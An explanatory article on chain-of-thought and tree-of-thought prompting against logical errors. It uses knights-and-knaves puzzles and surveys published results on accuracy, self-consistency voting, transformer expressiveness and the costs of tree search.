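# Chain-of-thought and tree-of-thought prompting against logical errors, and what to do when the prompt cannot be tuned

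## What logical errors are and what a prompt can change

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a large language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers at Google described the method in 2022. Tree-of-thought prompting followed in 2023 and turns the same idea into a search. The model proposes several possible next steps, rates how promising each one looks, and keeps some branches while abandoning others. People use both methods mostly on problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic, planning and logic puzzles, where a model that answers at once is more likely to go wrong.

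These methods are supposed to reduce logical errors, among other mistakes. A logical error is a conclusion that does not follow from the premises, or a failure to draw one that does. Suppose a prompt states that no reptiles have fur and that all snakes are reptiles, and the model answers that some snakes might have fur. The prompt contained all the necessary premises, so the error is in the inference. A model that names the wrong capital for Australia has made a factual error instead, and more careful deduction would probably not have helped.

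### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 runs. The prompt is the text present before the first run, such as the question, the instructions, and perhaps some examples. Changing the prompt changes the text on which the probabilities depend, but not the model's parameters, which are the numbers set by training. Each token added to the text also affects the probabilities of the tokens after it.

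Those probabilities come from two stages of training, which Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) describe in *Position*. Pre-training adjusts the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, most of it web pages. This stage does not reward validity as such. Good textbooks contain worked mistakes, so a model with only this training may continue a question with a wrong answer and then an explanation of why it is wrong, which is a good prediction of textbook prose. Post-training then adjusts the model on instructions paired with successful responses, and often on pairs of responses in which people preferred one. Chan and colleagues argue that after this stage it is fair to hold a model's output to standards of correctness. But the model still works by predicting the next token, and a sentence that begins with "therefore" can be a likely continuation without being valid.

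A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. Either can ask for a direct answer or for a chain of thought, meaning the reasoning steps that the model writes before its final answer. Solved examples do not always help. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether each conclusion followed. Mean accuracy was 82.7 percent zero-shot and 79.1 percent with four examples. With the examples, 786 answers changed from right to wrong and 546 changed from wrong to right. Another prompt added "Think through step by step" but required a reply of exactly one word. It did not beat the plain zero-shot prompt, but this is weak evidence about chain-of-thought prompting because a one-word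 reply leaves little room for written reasoning.

There is also the matter of how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token *i* a score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

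$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable, so two runs of the same prompt can end in different answers.

Self-consistency uses this variation by sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common final answer. Poddar and colleagues did something similar, sampling up to ten answers per syllogism, stopping early if the first five agreed, and taking a majority vote. A vote can remove mistakes that vary between runs, but not a mistake that appears in most of them.

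A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. This training usually involves reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet some goal, such as a correct final answer. Telling such a model to think step by step may add little.

### Validity and truth

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A valid argument can still have false premises and an absurd conclusion. An example is "All toasters are gold, and everything gold is a time machine, therefore all toasters are time machines." Invalid arguments whose premises and conclusion are all true cause more trouble in practice. An example is "All popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican,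 therefore John Paul II is a pope." Every line of that was true while he was pope, but the argument is invalid because a Swiss Guard who lives there would satisfy the same premises without being a pope.

So a test of logic has to ask whether the conclusion follows, and neither a true conclusion nor a false one settles that.

### A puzzle with knights and knaves

The logician Raymond Smullyan made popular a kind of puzzle about an island where every inhabitant is either a knight or a knave. Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Three inhabitants speak:

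- A says, "B is a knave."
- B says, "A and C are of the same kind."
- C says, "B is a knight."

What is each of them?

Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, write such puzzles as a chain of equivalences, since a speaker is a knight exactly when the statement is true. With each letter standing for "this person is a knight", the puzzle is

$$(A \Leftrightarrow \neg B) \land (B \Leftrightarrow (A \Leftrightarrow C)) \land (C \Leftrightarrow B)$$

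Three people can each be a knight or a knave, which gives eight possible assignments. If A is a knight, A's statement is true and B is a knave. If A is a knave, the statement is a lie and B is a knight. A and B therefore always differ, which leaves four assignments.

| A | B | C | B's statement | C's statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knave | knight | true, but B is a knave | false, but C is a knight |
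| knight | knave | knave | false, as it must be | false, as it must be |
| knave | knight | knight | false, but B is a knight | true, as it must be |
| knave | knight | knave | true, as it must be | true, but C is a knave |

Only the second row survives: A is a knight, and B and C are knaves.

Without C's statement, the table loses its last column, and the second and fourth rows both fit the remaining premises. C is a knave in both rows, so the premises still determine what C is, but not which of A and B is the knight. This shorter puzzle is Smullyan's own, from the selection on McGill University's *Knights and Knaves*, and its only question is "What is C?"

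A solver might reason that A is a knight, so B is a knave, so B's statement is false, so A and C are of different kinds, so C is a knave. The answer is right, but the reasoning is invalid because nothing in the shorter puzzle shows that A is a knight. A valid solution has to try both possibilities for A and show that C is a knave in each case.

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks individual steps with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The paper calls a step valid if it can be true along with the premises and its denial cannot. It calls a step contradictory if it cannot be true along with the premises and the earlier steps that passed the check. In the shorter puzzle, "C is a knave" is valid, while "A is a knight" is neither valid nor contradictory because the premises allow both it and its denial.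 The definition of validity is limited because it compares each step with the premises and ignores the reason given for it. In the bad argument above, none of the first four steps is valid, since each holds only if A is a knight, yet "C is a knave" still passes at the end.

Puzzles of this kind have been a common test for language models for some years. In 2024 Mondorf and Plank found that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, solved about 30 percent of three-person puzzles zero-shot, where guessing would solve one in eight. By September 2026 the best model that Ali and colleagues had trained with solver feedback solved 93 percent of a different collection. *Logic-RL* (2025) used the puzzles for training, so some models will have been trained on many of them. Accuracy barely changed when Mondorf and Plank replaced knights and knaves with "jabbas" and "tettes", so the familiar names seem to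 matter little.

### Kinds of logical error

Researchers have not agreed on a list of logical errors. Most of the errors they report fall into five kinds, and one faulty sentence can fit more than one kind.

A fallacious inference is a step whose form is invalid. For example, "If the fuse has blown, the lamp is off. The lamp is off. So the fuse has blown" is invalid because the bulb may have died instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a fallacy formal when it can be detected from the logical form of the reasoning, and reversing a conditional, as here, is the standard example. Two recent lists of models' errors include it but classify it differently. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) treats it as a failure of deduction called "reversed reasoning", while *LogicGraph* (2026) treats it as misreading the rule. A model's text will often fit either description.

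"A says that B is a knave, so C is a knave" skips a step. The conclusion follows from the puzzle's premises taken together, but not from the stated reason, and a reader cannot tell whether the missing part was a sound deduction or a guess. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which checks reasoning with an automated theorem prover, has a class for chains whose steps are each correct but do not together prove the conclusion, often because a key premise is missing.

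The solver who began with "A is a knight" made an unsupported assumption. Mondorf and Plank call this error "assuming statements to be true", one of six they list in models' solutions, and found it to be common only in Llama 2 7B, a small early model. The stronger Llama 3 70B mostly failed at a harder step, working out what follows from a lie. If a knave says "A is a knight and B is a knave", three combinations of A and B remain possible, and the model would miss some of them.

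A solver can miss a contradiction even when every earlier step is correct. If A is a knave in the full puzzle, then B is a knight, so B's statement is true and C is a knave like A. A solver who stops there and answers "knave, knight, knave" has overlooked that C called B a knight. That statement would be true, and a knave cannot say anything true. The contradiction shows that A is a knight.

The remaining kind of error is accepting a conclusion because it is believable. Poddar and colleagues give two examples with the same invalid form. In the first, all flowers need water and roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. In the second, all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. The first is much easier to mistake for a valid argument. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) cites an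 experiment in which participants called invalid syllogisms valid about 90 percent of the time when the conclusion was believable. The language models tested in the paper, which are now old, tended to make the same error.

It is hard to tell from the newer numbers how much of this belief bias remains. Poddar and colleagues measure it as accuracy where logic and belief agree minus accuracy where they conflict, and report an average of 10.8 points, with 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. But they count nonsense conclusions (about "blargs" and "zimons") as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 "agree" items are invalid, against only 20 of the 78 "conflict" items. A model that answered "invalid" to everything would show a bias of about 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B called roughly nine in ten syllogisms invalid, so its score probably reflects that tendency more than belief bias. It still made logical errors, of the other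 kind, by rejecting conclusions that did follow. The result for the best models is more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 percent where logic and belief agreed and 99.2 percent where they conflicted, which leaves almost no room for bias on problems this short.

A chain of thought can contain any of these errors and still reach the correct answer, as the solver's did with C. In the test set of Pham and colleagues, 47 percent of the chains of thought on deductive problems that contained a faulty step still reached the right answer. That figure should not be taken as a general rate, because they deliberately chose chains on which automatic judges had disagreed. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) finds flawed reasoning in 50 to 69 percent of correct answers from three small models, on tasks that mix logic with arithmetic and general knowledge. The share depends on the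 model and the grader, but it is substantial in both studies.

### What it means to tune a prompt

Tuning a prompt means writing several candidate wordings, running the model with each on the same questions, and keeping the wording that scores best. The questions must have known answers. Without them, one could see that a wording produces longer answers, or answers that agree with each other more often, but not whether it produces more correct ones.

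The questions also have to be separate from the final test, which is why they are called held-out examples. Suppose that twenty wordings each have a true accuracy of 70 percent and that their errors are independent. On a test of 100 questions, the luckiest of the twenty will score about 79. Someone who picks the winner on the test itself and then reports that score will overstate its accuracy by about nine points. The ideal prompt, the one that would score highest on the test, can be known only afterwards.

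Checking against known answers can also miss faulty reasoning, as the shorter puzzle shows. If the only question in the held-out examples is "What is C?", a wording that leads the model to assume that the first speaker is honest can score as well as one that leads it to check both cases, so tuning would not favor the second. Asking for A and B as well, with "cannot be determined" as a possible answer, would separate their scores.

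In some experiments, the prompt cannot be tuned at all, for instance because every model must get the same wording or because no questions with known answers are available.

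## Writing a chain-of-thought prompt and why it helps

A chain-of-thought prompt either asks the model to write out its reasoning or shows it solved examples that include reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of reasoning between each question and its answer in an ordinary few-shot prompt. They wrote eight arithmetic examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five arithmetic tests.

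For Smullyan's shorter puzzle, a prompt with one solved example might be:

> Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Answer "knight", "knave" or "cannot be determined".
>
> D says, "E and I are of the same kind." What is E?
>
> Suppose D is a knight. Then the statement is true, so E is also a knight. Suppose D is a knave. Then the statement is false, so E is not a knave. E is a knight in both cases. The answer is knight.
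>
> A says, "B is a knave." B says, "A and C are of the same kind." What is C?

The model continues from there. In both the example and the new puzzle, nobody can tell what the first speaker is, but the question still has an answer. The example's solution ends with a sentence in a fixed form, so a program can easily find the answer. Deleting the rest of the solution would turn this into a few-shot prompt for a direct answer.

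Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the examples and began the model's answer with a fixed sentence instead:

> Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A says, "B is a knave." B says, "A and C are of the same kind." What is C? Let's think step by step.

Their procedure calls the model twice. In the first call, the model writes its reasoning. In the second, it receives the prompt and that reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, among knight, knave and cannot be determined, the answer is", and completes the sentence. A program then takes the first text that has the right form. Few-shot prompts need only one call because the examples already show the model how to finish.

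A good chain for this puzzle would be:

> Suppose A is a knight. Then B is a knave, so B's statement is false. A and C are of different kinds, so C is a knave. Suppose A is a knave. Then B is a knight, so B's statement is true. A and C are of the same kind, so C is a knave. C is a knave in both cases. The answer is knave.

A faulty one might be:

> Suppose A is a knight. Then B is a knave, so B's statement is false. A and C are of different kinds, so C is a knave. Suppose A is a knave. Then B is a knight, so B's statement is true. C is of the same kind as B, so C is a knight. C could be either. The answer is cannot be determined.

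The faulty chain has the same layout as the solved example and only one wrong inference. B's statement matches C with A, but the chain matches C with B. A prompt can get a model to check both cases, but it can't guarantee that the model gets each case right.

### The original results

The models in the 2022 experiments are long out of date, so their scores don't predict how a current model would perform. Three of the tests come fairly close to pure logic. In the coin-flip task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the question is whether it is still heads up. In the shuffled-objects task, three people swap objects, and the question is who ends up with what. In the date-understanding task, the question is which date follows from a short description. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, tests arithmetic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

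| Task | Model and prompt | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, two people | LaMDA 137B, few-shot | 49.0 | 99.6 |
| Coin flip, four people | text-davinci-002, zero-shot | 12.8 | 91.4 |
| Three shuffled objects | text-davinci-002, zero-shot | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| Date understanding | PaLM 540B, few-shot | 49.0 | 65.3 |
| Date understanding | text-davinci-002, zero-shot | 49.3 | 67.5 |
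| GSM8K | PaLM 540B, few-shot | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GSM8K | text-davinci-002, zero-shot | 10.4 | 40.7 |

LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and text-davinci-002 is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The few-shot rows come from Wei and colleagues, and the zero-shot rows from Kojima and colleagues.

The direct score of 12.8 percent looks suspicious, because a coin is either heads up or not, so guessing should score about 50 percent. The low score suggests that something went wrong in reading off the answers. When Kojima and colleagues ran the task with the plainer closing phrase "The answer is", direct accuracy rose to 53.8 percent and chain-of-thought accuracy fell slightly, to 87.8. The gain from chain of thought therefore dropped from 78.6 points to 34.0. That is still large, but more than half of the original gain depended on a closing phrase that had nothing to do with reasoning.

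Suzgun and colleagues also tested the method in 2022, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) cites that work among the evidence for significant improvements on shuffled objects and the Temporal Sequences task.

Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which wrote fluent chains that made no sense. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA on GSM8K fell from 3.2 to 1.6 percent. On single-step word problems, the largest GPT-3's accuracy fell from 90.9 to 88.8 percent, presumably because there was little reasoning to write out.

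Wording mattered in both versions. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 opening sentences on MultiArith, another arithmetic test, where the model scored 17.7 percent with direct prompting. It scored 78.7 percent with "Let's think step by step", 74.5 with "Let's think about this logically", and 57.5 with "Let's think". It scored only 15.5 with "Abrakadabra!", so the gains didn't come merely from adding a sentence.

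In the few-shot version, LaMDA scored 99.6 percent on coin flips with examples that one of the paper's authors wrote. When two other authors wrote their own reasoning for the same questions, accuracy fell to 77.5 and 71.4 percent. The order of the examples also made a large difference on this task. In a preliminary test on reversing a list of five items, two authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

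The examples should also come from the same kind of task as the question, or at least have the same kind of answer. When Kojima and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 solved multiple-choice questions about common sense and then tested it on MultiArith, where the answers are numbers, it scored 27.0 percent. With arithmetic examples, it scored 88.2 percent. With the zero-shot sentence and no examples, it scored 78.7 percent, so someone without suitable examples is probably better off using none.

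### Why writing the steps helps

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks made of a stack of layers in which each layer works on the results of the one below. A layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but a calculation that depends on another's result usually has to wait for a later layer. Because the number of layers is fixed, the network can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces the next token.

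Written reasoning gets around this limit. Once the model has written "B is a knave", those words are part of its input and available from the bottom layer up. The model can then use all its layers to build on that result when it computes the next token. In the good chain above, each sentence depends only on the one or two before it and a line of the puzzle, whereas a direct answer requires the model to make all of those inferences in a single pass.

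Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned this idea into a theorem. They compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. For an input of length $n$ and any polynomial $T$,

$$\mathsf{SIZE}[T(n)] \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}[T(n), \log n, 1]$$

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about $T(n)$ gates can solve. The right side is the set that transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve by writing about $T(n)$ tokens before answering. The other two entries mean that the network's width needs to grow only logarithmically with $n$, and that its numbers can have a fixed number of digits. In the proof, the transformer writes the output of one gate per token. To compute each gate, it looks up the gate's two input values in the original input or the tokens already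 written, then combines them.

Without written steps, transformers of this kind can only solve problems in AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits of those gates. With somewhat more precise numbers, the limit is TC⁰, a larger class whose circuits can also include majority gates. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without chain of thought within TC⁰.

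A very short chain barely changes what a transformer can compute. Ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 possible values, so a parallel machine could try every possible chain at once and keep the consistent one. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that a chain whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length does not take a transformer beyond the limits that apply without a chain.

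Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer grows with the number of written steps. Their results, with examples, come to roughly this:

| Steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Some problems in TC⁰, and none outside it | Is a coin heads up after n possible flips? |
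| About log n | Perhaps slightly more | No reasoning problem known to benefit |
| About n | Simulate any finite-state machine | Where are five objects after n swaps? |
| About n² | Search a network of one-way links | Does "all A are Z" follow from a list of "all X are Y" premises? |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Can a set of facts and simple if-then rules all be true together? |

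The last two examples are logic problems. In the first, premises such as "all snakes are reptiles" and "all reptiles are animals" form a network of one-way links, and a conclusion of the same form follows if a path leads from its first term to its second. The other is Horn-clause satisfiability. Under standard assumptions, a transformer that doesn't write out intermediate steps cannot solve either problem for inputs of every length.

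The claims about what transformers cannot do rest on widely believed conjectures, for instance that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The proofs of what they can do apply to slightly idealized networks. Merrill and Sabharwal assume attention that averages evenly over the tokens it selects, a small change to how the network rescales its numbers, and precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Neither proof shows that ordinary training would find the right network, and Merrill and Sabharwal say so directly.

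Li and colleagues tested whether small transformers could learn such tasks. They trained networks to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five items, which is the shuffled-objects task with more objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20 percent, the same as guessing among five positions. Networks that wrote out each intermediate arrangement solved the task well. Some of the networks without written steps had the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets, but they still did poorly. So the networks needed to use their own intermediate results as input, not just to have more information to learn from.

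This account cannot explain all of the 2022 results. Tracking a coin only requires knowing whether the number of flips is odd or even, and Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough to do this. The theoretical limit for shuffled objects starts at five, so it does not apply to three. All these limits also concern inputs that can grow without bound, while the coin-flip questions involved only two or four people. LaMDA had plenty of layers for two coin flips but still scored 49 percent when answering directly. It had probably learned the small steps, which are much more common in ordinary text, but not how to do the whole calculation in one pass.

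Wei and colleagues also tested whether the content of the steps matters. They had LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no intermediate results. Accuracy on coin flips was 50.7 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for direct answers and 99.6 percent for real reasoning. Li and colleagues point out that their theory predicts this, because a dot carries no result for the next token to use. When the model gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, accuracy was 50.2 percent. So if a fixed output format puts the answer field before the explanation field, the explanation cannot help with the answer.

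### What the solved examples teach

Boshi Wang and colleagues tested whether solved examples teach a model how to reason, in which case bad reasoning in the examples would teach it to reason badly. They rewrote the examples so that the steps no longer made sense but the final answers were still right. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that is not in the problem, to get 39.

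They tried these prompts with text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Reasoning in scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Reasoning about something else | 11.0 |

The invalid examples kept over 80 percent of the accuracy of valid ones, as reported in the paper (39.5 percent compared with 48.5 percent). But they kept only about 73 percent of the improvement over direct answers (24.1 of 33.1 points). On a smaller set of factual questions that take two steps to answer, they kept about 76 percent of the improvement. When the model got the right answer after seeing invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always valid.

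So the examples taught the model little arithmetic, which it had already learned in training. They mostly showed it what kind of text to produce: steps about the question, in a sensible order, ending in an answer. This fits with the success of "Let's think step by step", which contains no reasoning. It also fits with the finding that changing the examples had little effect on Flan-PaLM, which had already been trained on chains of thought for these kinds of tasks.

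I would be wrong to conclude that validity doesn't matter, however, if "I" were someone choosing examples for a logic test.

The invalid examples still lowered accuracy by 9 points, and the experiment covered only arithmetic and factual questions. In the knights-and-knaves prompt, an equivalent example would be a solution that reaches the right answer through worthless reasoning, such as "D claims that E is of the same kind, and D should know, so E is a knight." A model that already checks both cases might ignore the bad example, but one that doesn't might copy it. Valid examples take little more effort to write, so there is no good reason to risk using invalid ones.

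### Self-consistency

A single chain can go wrong by bad luck, as the faulty one above did. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the vote over sampled chains to reduce this risk. The main experiments used 40 chains, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7. The method needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or "knight" and "knave".

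Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each chain has a probability $p$ of reaching the right one. If five chains are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.6$, the terms for three, four and five correct chains are about 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68, so voting raises accuracy from 60 percent to about 68. For $p = 0.4$, the total is 0.32, so voting lowers accuracy from 40 percent to about 32. With 25 chains, the accuracies become about 85 and 15 percent. More votes make the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

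The probability $p$ applies to a single question, not to a whole test. Suppose a model averages 60 percent per chain on a test, with 80 percent on half of the questions and 40 percent on the other half. Voting over five chains raises accuracy on the first half to about 94 percent and lowers it on the second to about 32 percent, for an average of 63 percent. The gain is 3 points, compared with the 8 points predicted by using 60 percent for every question.

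Voting over several chains works better on questions with more possible answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30 percent of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered. The full knights-and-knaves puzzle has eight possible answers, so if each of the seven wrong ones came up 10 percent of the time, the right one would win a large enough vote. If one wrong answer came up 35 percent of the time, it would win instead. Adding chains does not steadily raise accuracy on any question where a wrong answer is the most common, although the guide lists this as a property of the method. Many logic tests ask only whether a conclusion follows, so there are two possible answers and all the wrong votes go to the same one.

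The vote usually helped. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues report that it raised PaLM 540B's score from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K and from 88.2 to 91.2 percent on coin flips with four people. The most relevant result for logic is on RTE, which tests whether one piece of text follows from another. There, one chain of thought lowered PaLM's score from 84.8 percent with direct answers to 79.1, while a vote raised it to 86.3. UL2, a much smaller model, scored 50.4 percent on coin flips with one chain and 50.5 with a vote, about what guessing would produce.

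Generating forty chains takes about forty times as much computation as generating one, but five or ten usually bring most of the improvement. The vote also doesn't account for how each chain reached its answer. On Smullyan's shorter puzzle, a chain that assumes A is a knight and a chain that checks both cases each count as one vote for "knave".

Xuezhi Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K was much higher on questions where more of the chains agreed, so a split vote is a useful warning that the answer may be wrong. A unanimous vote is less reassuring when there are only two possible answers, because chains that are right 20 percent of the time agree exactly as often as chains that are right 80 percent of the time.

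## Running a tree-of-thought search

Self-consistency compares chains of thought only after the model has finished them. If most of the chains share a bad first step, the majority answer is usually wrong too. A tree-of-thought search compares partial solutions, so it can drop a bad start early or return to an earlier step and try another.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that most later work builds on. An ordinary program runs the search and calls the language model for particular jobs. The program stores states, each consisting of the problem and the steps written so far. Before running the program, someone has to choose how large a step is, how to propose steps, how to judge states, and what order to search in.

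### Steps, proposals and judgements

A step should be small enough that the model can write several good alternatives, but large enough that a judge can tell whether it helps. A single token is usually too small to judge. Yao and colleagues made each step one equation in an arithmetic game, one word in crosswords, and a whole plan in a writing task.

The program can get possible next steps from the model in two ways. It can run the same prompt several times, which suits long steps because two runs rarely produce the same paragraph, or it can ask for a list of different steps in one reply. Yao and colleagues preferred lists for short steps, where separate runs would often repeat each other. Sharon (2026), in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, is less keen on lists because models trained on human preferences tend to fall back on a few likely ideas.

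Separate runs also tend to produce repeated responses. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) collected eight responses to each of a set of creative prompts. An ordinary tree of thought at temperature 1.0 gave about 2.8 distinct responses out of eight, while a search that started each branch with a different explicit instruction gave about 4.9. They did not test logic problems, but the same method is easy to apply to them. The program can start one branch with "Suppose A is a knight" and another with "Suppose A is a knave" instead of relying on the model to generate both.

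The state evaluator is normally the same model with a different prompt. It can judge each state separately, with a score from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It can also compare all the states and vote for the best, which works better for qualities that are hard to score, such as whether a passage is coherent. The program can repeat either judgement and combine the results.

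Breadth-first search moves all its states forward one step at a time. From each state the model proposes $k$ next steps, the evaluator scores every resulting state, and the program keeps the best $b$:

$$S_t = \operatorname{top}_b \,\{[s,z] : s \in S_{t-1},\ z \in G(s,k)\}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of states kept after step $t$, $G(s,k)$ is the set of steps proposed from state $s$, and $[s,z]$ is $s$ with step $z$ added. After the last step, the model writes its answer from the highest-scoring state. The program never returns to the states it dropped.

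Depth-first search follows the most promising state as far as it can. When a state's score is at or below a set threshold, the program abandons that branch, goes back to the parent state, and tries the next proposal there. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for crosswords, which took up to ten steps, and breadth-first search for problems that took at most three steps.

### The knights-and-knaves puzzle as a tree

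In the full puzzle, A says that B is a knave, B says that A and C are of the same kind, and C says that B is a knight. Suppose that each step settles one person. A prompt for proposing steps might be:

> [The rules and the three statements.] We have established that A is a knave. List the possible next steps. Each step must determine one more person's type and name the statement it relies on.

A prompt for the evaluator might be:

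> [The rules and the three statements.] Settled so far: A is a knave, B is a knight. Check each settled person's statement as far as you can. Answer "impossible" if you find a contradiction and "possible" if you don't.

If a depth-first search happens to try "A is a knave" first, it runs like this:

```
Start
├── A is a knave
│   └── B is a knight (A's statement is a lie)
│       └── C is a knave (B's statement is true)
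│           └── C's statement is true, but C is a knave: go back
└── A is a knight
    └── B is a knave (A's statement is true)
        └── C is a knave (B's statement is a lie)
            └── C's statement is a lie, as it must be: solution
```

The branch "A is a knave" fails only when the search checks C's statement, after it has assigned a kind to all three people. The program then goes back up the branch, finds nothing else to try, and returns to the start to assume that A is a knight. A model writing a single chain could do the same, but only if it noticed the contradiction without a program to force the check, and models are often poor at finding their own errors.

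A breadth-first search that keeps two states follows both branches to the end, and checking C's statement eliminates one. If it keeps only one state, it has to choose between "A is a knave" and "A is a knight" at the first level. Neither contradicts anything yet, so an accurate evaluator should rate both as possible, and the search has to guess. The evaluator could tell them apart only by solving the rest of the puzzle.

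### Judging a state and testing for a solution

The judgements made along a branch estimate how promising each state is, while the last check decides whether the state solves the problem. Sharon describes tree of thought in the terms of classical search, where the first is a heuristic and the second a goal test, and notes that some earlier versions confuse the two.

In Yao and colleagues' crossword experiments, the search had no goal test. It returned the deepest board it had reached and solved 4 of 20 crosswords. If it had always returned the best board it reached, it would have solved 7.

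*Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought* (Long, 2023) gives more of the work to ordinary software. A prompter asks the model for the next step, a checker tests the result, a memory module stores every state, and a controller decides whether to continue or go back. Long built this for small Sudoku-like puzzles in which each row and column must contain every digit once. The checker applied those rules directly. The controller went back if a board broke them or if it had tried more than five continuations of the same board.

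With gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, this search solved all ten 3×3 puzzles, nine of ten 4×4 puzzles and eight of ten 5×5 puzzles. Few-shot chain-of-thought prompts solved about half of the larger ones. Ten puzzles per size is a very small test, but the design has a clear advantage because a program checks rows and columns without reading errors. This check doesn't establish whether a valid board can be completed, so the search may spend many of its 100 rounds on one that can't be.

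A checker for knights and knaves would be just as easy to write, but the same program could try all eight assignments and solve the puzzle without a language model. The approach makes more sense when there are too many possibilities to try, or when a program can check only some of the rules.

### What a search costs

Suppose the model proposes three steps per state, the program keeps two states, the tree has three levels, and the evaluator judges each proposal three times. The first level starts from one state and produces 3 proposals. The other two levels each start from two states and produce 6 proposals. With one call per proposal and one per judgement, the search takes 15 calls for proposals and 45 for judgements, or 60 in total, compared with one call for a chain of thought. If one call can list three proposals, the proposals need only 5 calls, but the total is still 50.

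In general, with $k$ proposals per state, $b$ states kept (where $b \le k$), $T$ levels and $m$ judgements per proposal, the search makes

$$k + (T-1)bk \ \text{ proposals and } \ m\,[k + (T-1)bk] \ \text{ judgements.}$$

Many of these calls are short, so the number of tokens is a fairer measure than the number of calls. On the arithmetic game described below, a tree generated about 5,500 tokens per problem, roughly 80 times as many as a chain, which generated about 67. Yao and colleagues put the usual range at 5 to 100 times. Comparing a tree with a single chain unfairly favors the tree, because the same number of tokens would be enough for a vote over many chains.

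### Game of 24

The best-known result comes from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each step in the tree combines two numbers and leaves one fewer. Yao and colleagues ran 100 fairly hard games on GPT-4 in May 2023, with three judgements per state:

| Method | Games solved (percent) |
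|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3 |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9.0 |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49 |
| Tree, one state kept | 45 |
| Tree, five states kept | 74 |

About 60 percent of the chains could no longer reach a solution after the first equation, which explains why chain of thought did so badly and why a search helped so much. The fairest comparison for the tree's 74 percent is probably the 49 percent for the best of a hundred chains, a lead of 25 points, rather than the 4 percent for a single chain. A hundred chains use slightly more tokens than one tree, and anyone can pick out a correct solution among them by checking the arithmetic.

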